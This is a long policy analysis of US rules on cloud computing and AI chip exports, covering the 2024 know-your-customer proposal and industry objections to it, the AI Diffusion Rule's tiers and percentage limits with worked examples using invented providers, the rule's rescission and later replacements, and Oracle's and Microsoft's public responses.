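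Cost was another complaint. SIIA estimated that identification programmes would cost the industry $2.5 billion a year. It based this on American banks, which spent about 5.2% of their revenue on KYC compliance in 2019, and applied the same percentage to the US IaaS industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. The estimate is rough and may well be too high, because banks also have to search their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, whereas the identification programmes mainly involved identifying customers. BIS also believed that many providers already collected the basic information.

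CCIA argued that the rule exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The emergency-powers law behind it applies to dealings with a foreign element, but a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. BIS had tried to avoid this problem by exempting American customers from full verification, but it still told providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. CCIA was therefore probably right that providers would have to check American customers, but it is less clear that this would have made the rule illegal.

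### The dispute over AI reports

Commenters objected more strongly to the reports on AI training, for legal and practical reasons. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. BSA explained that a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name and method of payment, but other records need a court order, and the content of communications needs a warrant. The AI report would have required a provider to send basic details, and perhaps other records and content, without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

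SIIA raised the same objection and added that an executive order cannot override a statute. This legal objection was more serious than the predictions about customers' behaviour, because it would have applied even if everyone had wanted to cooperate. The joint letter only asked the Commerce Department to clarify how the rule and the Act fitted together.

Providers also said they did not have much of the information. SIIA said a provider normally sees how much computing a customer uses and on what type of equipment, but not the customer's model, what it can do or how the customer trains it. BSA added that many contracts forbid providers to look at their customers' data. In Vesterlund's case, the provider could report the 20,000 chips from its own records, but it would have to rely on Vesterlund to be honest about Vesterlund's security failures.

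The definitions made this harder. The rule defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, with no minimum size. It defined the models of concern partly by their potential use in hacking, disinformation or "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up information or access). SIIA feared that providers would have to question almost every foreign customer. It asked BIS to exclude fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a relatively small amount of extra training.

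BSA suggested a simpler test, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. It admitted that this would miss powerful small models and cover some large computing jobs that had nothing to do with dangerous AI, but providers could at least measure the number of operations. BSA also wanted foreign customers to report to the US government themselves, with the provider only checking that they had done so.

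This would avoid most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, since the provider would no longer hand over the customer's records. It would also move the work and much of the legal risk from the cloud provider to the customer, which is presumably part of why a group with cloud providers among its members liked it. Still, BSA was more open to the basic idea of KYC requirements than CCIA was, and thought they could play "an important role" if they concentrated on the most capable models. Microsoft took a similar position in 2023 and may have helped to shape BSA's comment, though the comment does not show which members did.

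Feldgoise and Dohmen supported a computing threshold as the best of several imperfect options, but they advised BIS to persuade allies to adopt similar rules before requiring the AI reports. If only American providers had to report, foreign developers could rent elsewhere, and allied governments might resent the United States for collecting information about their companies' models.

They also questioned whether BIS was watching the right activity. Hackers don't need to train a model, because they can download capable ones. Cybercriminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta released openly. If BIS was mainly worried about hacking, it might do better to monitor cloud services for the use of dangerous models, although the two researchers were not sure that this was technically possible. If BIS had a different concern, it needed to say what it was.

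### What became of the rule

The law firm Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule with new duties for providers, perhaps in a narrower form. BIS had not done so by 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's October 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports and the special requirements for foreign resellers.

Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so the Commerce Department could still have used it to finish the rule on direct foreign customers. No final rule is known as of December 2026. The associations had asked the department to separate the AI reports from the identity checks, and the revocation largely had that effect. But neither part has become law, so the four companies have not had to build the programmes they had complained about.

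### Two bills on renting chips

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS require a licence before certain customers use a chip over a network. This is stricter than the 2024 proposal, under which a foreign customer could usually rent any chip as long as the provider knew who the customer was and reported large training runs. The Act would not stop any rentals immediately, because BIS would first have to decide which chips, customers and uses to control.

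Vesterlund might not notice any difference if BIS limited its rules to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A Danish company with a Chinese parent might need a licence to rent advanced chips, as it already does to buy them.

The Act could also deal with the problem of foreign subsidiaries. Since US export controls already cover chips abroad, BIS might be able to apply a remote access rule to a provider's Malaysian subsidiary, or even to an unrelated Malaysian company that owned American chips. That would weaken the argument AWS made in 2024, because customers could not escape the rule by moving to a foreign provider that also had to follow it. Customers could still move to a provider that used Chinese chips, and BIS would find it harder to enforce the rule against a company with no business in the United States.

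The Cloud Security Act is much less strict because it would let providers decide whether to report suspected misuse. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it with John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China. Gottheimer said it would give American companies "the legal clarity they need" to report bad actors.

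The associations had asked for legal clarity, among other things, in 2024. A provider worried about breaking the Stored Communications Act might be more willing to report a suspicious customer if Congress expressly allowed it. The bill would also spare providers from questioning thousands of harmless customers, because a provider would need to act only when it suspected something and chose to report it.

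A voluntary system relies on providers to report customers, but providers have a financial reason not to. Reporting Vesterlund could cost its provider a $140 million contract, and the provider would face no penalty for not reporting it. Even a conscientious provider might miss a front company that paid on time and behaved like any other customer. The bill would help most where a provider already wanted to report a customer but its lawyers had advised against it. No public count of such cases exists.

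The four companies' views on the two bills are not established. Their associations' comments in 2024 suggest that the companies would accept voluntary reporting more readily than a licence requirement. They might also prefer controls on a few countries of concern to a rule for every foreign customer, which was the position taken in the joint letter. But those comments concerned a different rule, and a company that objected to paperwork for all its foreign customers might not object to losing a few Chinese customers.

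### What lobbying disclosures can show

Companies that lobby Congress and federal agencies have to file public reports every quarter. Each company lists its lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. It also reports its total lobbying spending for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

If Oracle, for example, listed the Remote Access Security Act in a lobbying report, the report would show that someone followed the bill on its behalf, but not whether Oracle supported the bill, opposed it or wanted to change one definition. It also would not show how much of the money went to that bill, since a large company may list dozens of subjects in a single report.

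It is also hard to interpret a company's report that doesn't mention a bill. Lobbyists sometimes describe their work in general terms, such as "export controls" or "cloud computing". Under the law, a reply to a published request for comments is not a lobbying contact, so a company could file a detailed objection to a rule like the 2024 one without mentioning it in a disclosure. Trade associations file their own reports, which don't show which members asked for the lobbying or which would have preferred none.

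## The text of the AI Diffusion Rule and its effect on large and small cloud providers

The 2024 proposal was about who rents computing power, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have limited where cloud providers could put their chips. No company ever had to comply with these limits, but it is hard to understand what the four companies said about the rule without knowing them. Although the limits were the same for every American provider, they left Microsoft, Amazon and Google plenty of room in most places and Oracle, by most estimates, too little in Malaysia.

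### A licence for every destination

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, including countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that had previously bought them freely. But it made so many exceptions that a buyer's treatment depended mostly on the country where the chips would go and the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

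Tier One consisted of twelve European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A company there could receive any number of chips without a licence, as long as its ultimate parent was also from Tier One or the United States. The Australian subsidiary of a Malaysian company, for example, would not qualify. The company also had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced closed models. BIS would by default refuse licences to send chips to Tier Three countries or to the foreign subsidiaries of Tier Three companies.

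Every other country was in Tier Two, which put Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore in the same group as Yemen. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the US government believed none of these countries had yet adopted strong enough controls of their own on advanced chips.

### Ways into a Tier Two country

The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP) instead of counting chips. A chip's TPP is its advertised speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an H100's TPP as 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. Dividing the rule's limits by that number converts them into H100-equivalents.

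A buyer and its subsidiaries could together receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence if the buyer signed a statement that the exporter passed on to BIS. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, and that universities and hospitals placed many of them. Patel and colleagues saw this exemption as a loophole. They thought smugglers might already be buying in small quantities and could continue to do so through shell companies, although they would leave more of a paper trail.

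For larger orders, BIS would normally grant licences until the country had received 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents, after which it would refuse them. This allocation was for 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and a government could double it by making an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Newer chips would use it up faster because each has a higher TPP. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculates that the allocation would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A single cloud company could use a country's whole allocation on one cluster.

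A company could avoid the country allocation by becoming a "validated end user", a company whose security BIS had approved in advance. National status covered one company in one country, with a limit that rose in steps from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

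Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was open only to companies from the United States and Tier One, and it let them build in any number of Tier Two countries with a single approval. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips would not count against a country's allocation. UVEU status was the obvious choice for an American cloud provider with data centres worldwide.

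### What a UVEU had to do

The company that owned the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, the operator needed UVEU status too. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". Patel and colleagues thought this might take longer because four government departments had to approve each application. After approval, the company had to tell BIS 180 days before chips arrived at a data centre in a new location, and 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another.

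Many of the security standards came from FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data centres every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China or other Tier Three countries. Twice a year, it had to tell BIS how many advanced chips it had at each facility.

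Harithas noted that much of this was already routine for the big cloud companies. The cost would have been a greater burden for a smaller provider, as it would be under Microsoft's 2023 plan for licensing data centres.

A UVEU also needed special permission to train a controlled model in a Tier Two country, or to rent chips to a customer from outside Tier One that wanted to train one. A controlled model was a closed model that had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train and was more capable than any openly published model. But a UVEU could let foreign customers, including Chinese companies, run finished models on its chips. The text excluded only military and intelligence bodies and certain harmful uses. Patel and colleagues believed that the government had allowed this on purpose, so that Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would come to depend on American clouds and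 the United States could later cut them off.

The rule's list of warning signs included a milder version of the know-your-customer (KYC) idea. A provider that helped a customer from outside Tier One train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider or the customer might need to apply for a licence.

### The percentage limits, with numbers

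A UVEU could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and Tier One, and at most 7% in any one Tier Two country. A UVEU with its headquarters in the United States, where all four companies have theirs, also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. The total included all advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. It would include chips that a cloud provider had designed for itself, if they were powerful enough, but apparently not chips that it leased.

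Marlow and Tilden are two invented American cloud providers. Marlow owns five times as much computing power as Tilden.

| H100-equivalents | Marlow | Tilden |
|---|---|---|
| Total owned | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Minimum in the United States (50%) | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum in all Tier Two countries together (25%) | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Maximum in any one Tier Two country (7%) | 70,000 | 14,000 |

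Suppose that each company wants 40,000 of its chips to be in Malaysia. That is 4% of Marlow's computing power, so Marlow still has room for another 30,000. For Tilden it is 20%, nearly three times the 7% limit. To comply, Tilden would need to own about 571,000 chips in total, so it would have to buy 371,000 more and install them in other countries. Harithas put the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, Tilden would have to spend more than $9 billion on chips elsewhere to keep its site in Malaysia. Each further chip in Malaysia would then require about 13 more in other countries.

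Being small matters because some needs do not shrink in proportion to the provider. A customer who needs 40,000 chips in one place needs that many whatever the provider's size, and a site that is too small may not justify its own power connection and security staff. If Tilden wanted only 8,000 chips in Malaysia, it would be in the same position as Marlow.

Tilden could divide the chips among three countries, for example 14,000 each in Malaysia and India and 12,000 in Brazil. It would then meet both the 7% and the 25% limits, but it would have three sites to guard and certify, and none would suit the customer who wanted all 40,000 chips at one site.

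A large provider could also exceed the limits by concentrating its chips in one country. If Marlow had 150,000 chips in Tier Two countries and 100,000 of those were in Malaysia, it would be well within the 25% limit but over the 7% per-country limit. No company could use its full 25% without placing chips in at least four Tier Two countries.

The percentages applied only to companies with UVEU status. Tilden could instead have applied for national status, which BIS's guidance opened to companies from anywhere outside Tier Three. That would have allowed it about 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia by the end of 2025. Tilden would have needed a separate approval for every other Tier Two country where it wanted to build on that scale. It would also have had to give BIS a list of its customers, which UVEUs did not have to do, and perhaps wait while the two governments negotiated assurances.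 The rule would therefore have made Tilden's plans in Malaysia slower and less certain, but not necessarily ended them.

### Analysts' estimates for the four companies

Patel and colleagues compared the limits with their own site-by-site records of existing and planned data centres. They expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to get UVEU status without much difficulty. They estimated that for the next few years all the major American cloud companies would have well over half of their computing power in the United States, and comfortably more than 75% in the United States and Tier One together.

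Microsoft's planned investments would put it "right up against the line" of the 7% limit in Malaysia, and Oracle was "way over the limitations". Patel and colleagues concluded that Oracle stood to lose the most, and called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their data support the claim that they would gain an advantage over foreign and smaller competitors, but that advantage does not show that the three companies shaped the rule.

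Harithas similarly thought that Oracle's plan to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia would probably take the company over the 7% limit unless it expanded aggressively in Tier One countries. As a rough illustration, if Oracle spent only a quarter of that money on chips at $25,000 each, it would have 65,000 chips in Malaysia and would need about 930,000 worldwide to stay within the limit.

The two estimates are not fully independent, since Harithas took much of his data from SemiAnalysis. They also rely on companies' plans, which can change. Analysts usually measure a data centre by its electricity supply, but the rule counted the advanced chips that a company owned. A large data centre may be full of ordinary servers or of chips that belong to another company. Even so, the estimates would be wrong about Malaysia only if Oracle had a very large number of chips elsewhere.

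### Malaysia and other sites

Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer more than any other country. SemiAnalysis's data showed Malaysia's data centre capacity growing from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of the 2027 capacity suitable for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Malaysia's allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents would use only 70 megawatts of this if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network.

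The owners of the other buildings would have needed tenants who could get chips in some other way. Many owners had borrowed heavily and would have had to repay their loans even if their buildings stood empty while they waited for national status. Harithas expected them to lease space to American and other Tier One companies that already had UVEU status. The rule could therefore have helped a large American provider rent Malaysian data centres, possibly on good terms, although the provider's own 7% limit would have restricted how much it could take. Patel and colleagues thought Microsoft would have no room to fill the gap.

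American officials had reason to worry about Malaysia in particular, because Harithas reported that ByteDance was likely to be leasing 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027.

India had almost as much planned capacity as Malaysia, at about 3,000 megawatts, but more of it was for American cloud companies, which gave India some protection. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could even have gained. They had previously needed a licence for any quantity of advanced chips, and the rule would have let them buy small amounts without one. Australia, a Tier One country with about 3,000 megawatts planned, was well placed to take projects that could no longer go to Southeast Asia. Because so much work could move to other countries, Patel and colleagues thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much.

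### The case for the rule

BIS meant the rule to address two ways Chinese companies had got around its earlier controls: buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence, and using the rental gap. According to Jenner & Block, the rule also responded to growing demand for AI technology from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had foreign policy ambitions of their own.

In the introduction to the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited American intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. BIS also described benefits, such as better access to health care and education, if trustworthy companies ran the models under secure conditions. It therefore chose approvals and quotas over a ban.

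The percentage limits were meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries, which is what the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would do in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Unlike a fixed number, a percentage also lets a trusted company build more abroad as it grows at home.

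The White House said that the 7% allowance would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", but this was true only for the largest companies. To place even 200,000 chips in a single country, a company would need nearly three million in total. A company that used its whole 25% across several countries would still need 800,000 to place 200,000 abroad. Tilden could have had 50,000 at most.

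The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defended the approach on more general grounds. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* argued that a lack of computing power was holding back every major AI company worldwide, both in developing models and in making them widely available. It concluded that controlling chips was the most promising way for the United States to influence where AI power went.

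Neither Patel and colleagues nor Harithas was convinced by the usual objection that countries in Tier Two would buy from China instead, at least in the short term. Harithas cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, most of them much faster. China would probably keep its chips for its own companies.

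Harithas was more worried about the long term. He thought India, the Gulf states and other ambitious countries would resent having to stay a generation behind, and might cooperate on simpler chips of their own or build on China's openly published models. He believed the rule would work only while American technology remained so much better that complying was worth the trouble.

Patel and colleagues thought that the rule made sense if access to computing power over the next few years would decide whether the United States or China led the world, but that it would mainly harm American companies if AI took longer to have much effect on the economy. Progress since then has been very fast, which strengthens the case for the rule. It does not show that 7% was the right number, and BIS's public explanations gave no calculation for it.

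### Rescission and the search for a replacement

Harithas and Gibson Dunn both expected President Trump's administration to keep much of the rule, but BIS announced its rescission in May 2025, saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS also objected to the burden on companies and the harm to diplomatic relations. Comments on the rule were due by 15 May. Two days later, the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed 67, far fewer than the KYC proposal had received.

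BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them as the policy statement on chips for training AI, advice on preventing the diversion of chips, and a document on how existing prohibitions apply to advanced Chinese chips. None of them limited how much an American cloud provider could build in a given country.

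The administration also made arrangements with individual countries. The United States signed an agreement with the UAE in May 2025, and BIS later said that it was approving the UAE government and certain companies under that agreement to receive advanced chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the UAE's access to these chips and let it negotiate for more.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that the department denied it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, but that it was planning a formal new approach. Some reports treated the draft worldwide licensing rule, which the department withdrew in March 2026, as a return to the Biden policy.

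Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that, before BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese parents, Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether such a gap had existed. The Diffusion Rule's text may explain how such a gap could have arisen. The rule removed the most powerful chips from an older section on Chinese-owned companies abroad because its new worldwide licence requirement would cover them. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could argue that neither section applied.

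### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and said the rule had come from the Treasury and the National Security Council. It took effect four days later. Gayed (2026) reports in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the new rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it.

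Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, which further narrows the rental gap. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expected much more scrutiny of sales to other companies' data centres abroad.

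The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks people may divert the chips from those countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the supplier reports the transaction.

This is much better for Tilden than the 2025 rule. Tilden can put 40,000 chips in Malaysia without counting how many it has elsewhere, while a Malaysian competitor would need a licence for the same chips. Marlow gets the same exemption, so the rule no longer favours the larger of the two companies. Both would have to look carefully at their Chinese customers, because a data centre that rents those customers too much computing power could need a licence for its chips.

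## Signed public statements on the AI Diffusion Rule

Executives at Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon criticised the AI Diffusion Rule under their own names, and Google criticised it in a filing. Amazon and Google said much less than Oracle and Microsoft. Oracle spoke first and wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule. Microsoft first said it could comply, then six weeks later asked the new Trump administration to remove the limits on chip numbers and keep the security standards.

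Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, made the company's case in three blog posts. On 19 December, he attacked a leaked draft of the rule in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). He returned to the draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) on 5 January, eight days before the government announced the rule. On 4 February, he discussed the final text in *America Last* (Glueck, 2025).

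The posts are sarcastic and full of jokes about video games, and some of their complaints apply only to the drafts. Glueck mocked BIS for including Switzerland among the 20 countries favoured in the leaked version, then objected that the final rule, which favoured 18, had dropped Switzerland and Poland.

### Whether the industry had a say

Glueck complained that BIS had not consulted the industry and had issued an "interim final rule". For an ordinary proposal, such as the know-your-customer (KYC) rule of January 2024, an agency publishes a text and reads comments before deciding. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency may revise it afterwards. On 5 January, Glueck wrote that there had been no comment period and that the rule would apply 60 days after publication.

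In the published version, BIS gave companies more time, allowing them 120 days to comply and a year for three paragraphs of the requirements for approved data centres. The public could comment during the same 120 days. In Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called this period "very long" and hoped the next administration would take full advantage of it. Michael Horowitz, a professor who had worked in Biden's Pentagon, said it was much longer than usual and that he understood officials had extended it because of the industry's concerns. If so, complaints like Oracle's had some effect before the rule came out.

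Glueck was still right that companies had no formal chance to comment before BIS issued a binding text. The "broad interagency process" that Gibson Dunn described took place within the government. But in his February post, Glueck repeated the complaint without mentioning the comment period then under way. He wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal, since he saw no AI crisis that couldn't wait 90 days. A new rule would probably have taken much longer than that, since BIS had proposed its KYC rule more than a year earlier and still hadn't finished it.

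### How much of the cloud the rule covered

According to Glueck, the rule regulated nearly all commercial cloud computing worldwide for the first time. He argued that most customers used AI chips for harmless purposes, such as detecting fraud or running business software, and that BIS should have written a rule for the few dangerous uses.

He had a point about the lack of precedent. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms that the licence requirement was worldwide. Since 2009, BIS had generally treated renting out computing power as outside its rules, but the Diffusion Rule set conditions on renting chips to train the most advanced models. When BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would then restrict renting out raw computing power. But "nearly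 all" was an exaggeration, because the rule's limits applied to advanced AI chips and much of the cloud runs on ordinary processors.

Many harmless buyers would not have needed a licence either. In January, Glueck dismissed the exemption for small orders as almost meaningless because he understood the draft to make all exporters to a country share a low cap. The final rule gave each buyer its own allowance of about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year. Breaking Defense reports that the White House valued this at tens of millions of dollars, and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the buyer could spread it over any number of shipments.

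That would be plenty for most hospitals or banks that buy their own chips. It would help a bank that rents computing power much less, because the bank would depend on the limits of a cloud provider that buys chips for thousands of customers at once. Glueck's complaint is therefore stronger for cloud customers than for other AI users.

In December, he also called the controls on model weights the most absurd idea in the draft. BIS would control a closed model, but not the same model once its developer published it. This is a real gap, but a control on closed models can still keep a developer from sending one to China, and BIS has no practical way to recall a model that anyone can download.

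Glueck cited a study in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the language models of the time gave no meaningful advantage to someone planning a large biological attack. He accepted that later models might. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so the study is little help in deciding whether to control them.

### Glueck's arithmetic

In the February post, Glueck discussed the limits for companies with Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status, which he called the "50/25/7 percent" rule. A provider with this status could place at most 25% of its AI computing power in Tier Two and 7% in any one Tier Two country. Glueck divided 25 by 7, got 3.57, and concluded that the rule effectively reduced 143 countries to three and a half. He wrote that most of the others would get no chips from American providers with UVEU status.

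This does not follow, because 7% was the most a provider could place in one country, and it could place less. It could have put 1% in each of 25 countries, for example. Glueck's division gives the minimum number of countries a provider needed to use its full allowance, which was four, not the maximum.

His better objection was to using percentages at all. The limits depended on every advanced chip a provider owned, whatever its purpose, so a provider that installed chips for computer games in Texas could put more chips in Malaysia. Having a million chips in Texas would not reduce any danger posed by 50,000 in Malaysia.

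That is a strong argument against using percentages to prevent smuggling or misuse, but percentages do serve the government's other aim of keeping most AI infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. Swanson (2025), in *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.’s Global Spread*, reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compared AI data centres to chip and battery factories, which had moved abroad and cost the country hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back.

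### Security standards written for government data

Most of Glueck's complaints about UVEU status concerned FedRAMP High, the US government standard on which BIS based many of its security requirements. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High process, which Glueck described as "not for the faint of heart". He saw no reason for a commercial data centre abroad to meet requirements meant for American government data, and thought the audits, staffing rules and access controls would change the economics of building one.

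He also claimed that no data centre outside the United States complied with FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. Read literally, that control would have disqualified almost every foreign site, which BIS can hardly have intended in a programme for building data centres abroad. The problem was a reason to adapt the standard for foreign sites, but a weak reason to abandon the whole rule.

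Cost was a more serious problem. Some providers install a small cloud inside a bank's building, and Glueck read the rule as requiring the same standards there as at a provider's largest sites. A yearly outside assessment and round-the-clock security cost far more per chip when a site has only a few hundred. He also asked how the rule would apply to a national health system, or to a "sovereign" cloud that a provider runs for a foreign government, which might not want to need an American agency's permission for its computers.

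### Whether customers would turn to China

Glueck mainly argued that countries unable to get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. In January, he wrote that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80% "and hand it to the Chinese". He cited a Wall Street Journal article but gave no calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate that the major American cloud companies, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips, would keep more than 75% of their computing power in the United States and Tier One, where the rule was least restrictive.

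Glueck argued that China could make up for worse chips by using more of them, a principle he called "Mario's Law" after the video game character. This is partly true. A customer could match 10,000 fast chips with 40,000 that are a quarter as fast, but the electricity bill would be four times as high if each weaker chip drew as much power as a fast one. A company that answers millions of separate requests can divide them among the chips fairly easily. Training one large model is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results, and a larger group needs more connections.

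If China can simply use more of its own chips, as Mario's Law implies, it is also unclear why the United States should keep its chips out of China at all. Glueck nevertheless called the Tier Three ban appropriate. He could answer that China can't make enough chips, and he did credit earlier controls on chipmaking with hampering its industry. But if China doesn't have enough chips for its own companies, it would struggle to supply 143 other countries. Harithas and Patel and colleagues made a similar point about the short term when they analysed the rule in early 2025.

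The long-term risk is harder to dismiss. Glueck compared it to Huawei winning much of Africa's telecommunications market with Chinese subsidies, and Microsoft later made the same comparison. But Huawei had plenty of cheap equipment to sell, while Chinese AI chips were scarce in early 2025. Nobody can tell from the Diffusion Rule which side was right, because BIS never enforced its limits.

### Chips "on rails"

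BIS worried that someone might move exported chips to China or combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Glueck thought either was very unlikely in an American provider's data centre, because the provider owns the chips and earns money from them, so it would notice if they went missing. He described most of the chips as "on rails", meaning tied to a particular system, and added that the largest data centres use so much electricity that nobody could hide one.

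He was probably right about theft. A provider with staff on site should know where its chips are, unlike a distributor that sells them to a shell company. But because of the rental gap, people can misuse chips without stealing them, and a careful inventory would not show what a Chinese customer was training.

In February, Glueck went further and said that cloud companies knew exactly "how they are being used". The year before, two trade groups, SIIA and BSA, whose members include Oracle, had told the Commerce Department nearly the opposite when they objected to the AI reports in the KYC rule.

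The two accounts fit different services. Oracle knows what the chips running its own accounting software are doing, but it knows much less about what customers do when they rent a thousand chips and run their own software. Glueck's examples, which included finance software, games and money-laundering checks, were mostly finished applications, while the government was mainly concerned with training powerful models.

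### What Oracle would have accepted

Oracle supported some controls. In January, Glueck said the United States "must" control two activities abroad: using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). He suggested restricting particular users of very large numbers of chips. In February, he said the government should use every tool it had to keep China from getting American chips for new frontier models.

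Glueck also wanted the government to identify the very large data centres, who controlled them and who their customers were, and then to focus regulation there. This was close to a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for the biggest sites. Oracle therefore publicly accepted that a provider might have to tell the government about some customers, though Glueck did not say whether it should do so regularly or only when asked.

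He described sites with "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) as the ones truly capable of training frontier models. Yet 20,000 H100s could reach the threshold in Biden's 2023 order in about five months. A rule limited to the sites he described would miss a cluster of that size, unless it also covered what customers did at smaller sites.

### Microsoft before and after the inauguration

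Microsoft's first response was much friendlier. On 13 January, the day the government announced the rule, Brad Smith said in a statement quoted by Swanson that Microsoft could "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and meet its customers' needs around the world. He did not say that he supported the rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided".

On 27 February, five weeks after Trump took office, Smith used Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* to ask for major changes to the rule. He wanted the administration to stop putting American friends and allies in Tier Two and to remove the limits on the number of chips. His examples were Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Smith was asking for a change to the whole system, although the Israeli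 newspaper Globes presented it as a request for Israel in *Microsoft: Exempt Israel from AI-chip export restrictions* (2025). His examples did not include Malaysia, where analysts had expected Microsoft to come closest to its 7% limit.

Smith argued that customers need confidence in future supply. A customer that moves its business to Microsoft's cloud in Warsaw needs to know that it can rent more computing power there in three years. If it fears that a quota will run out, it may choose another supplier now, even though Microsoft still has chips to offer. The limits could therefore do harm before any provider reached them. Smith's argument is hard to reconcile with his assurance in January that Microsoft could meet customers' needs under the rule, although he may have heard from more worried customers since.

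He also argued that exports paid for investment at home. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The company had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, which would use electrical generators made in Indiana.

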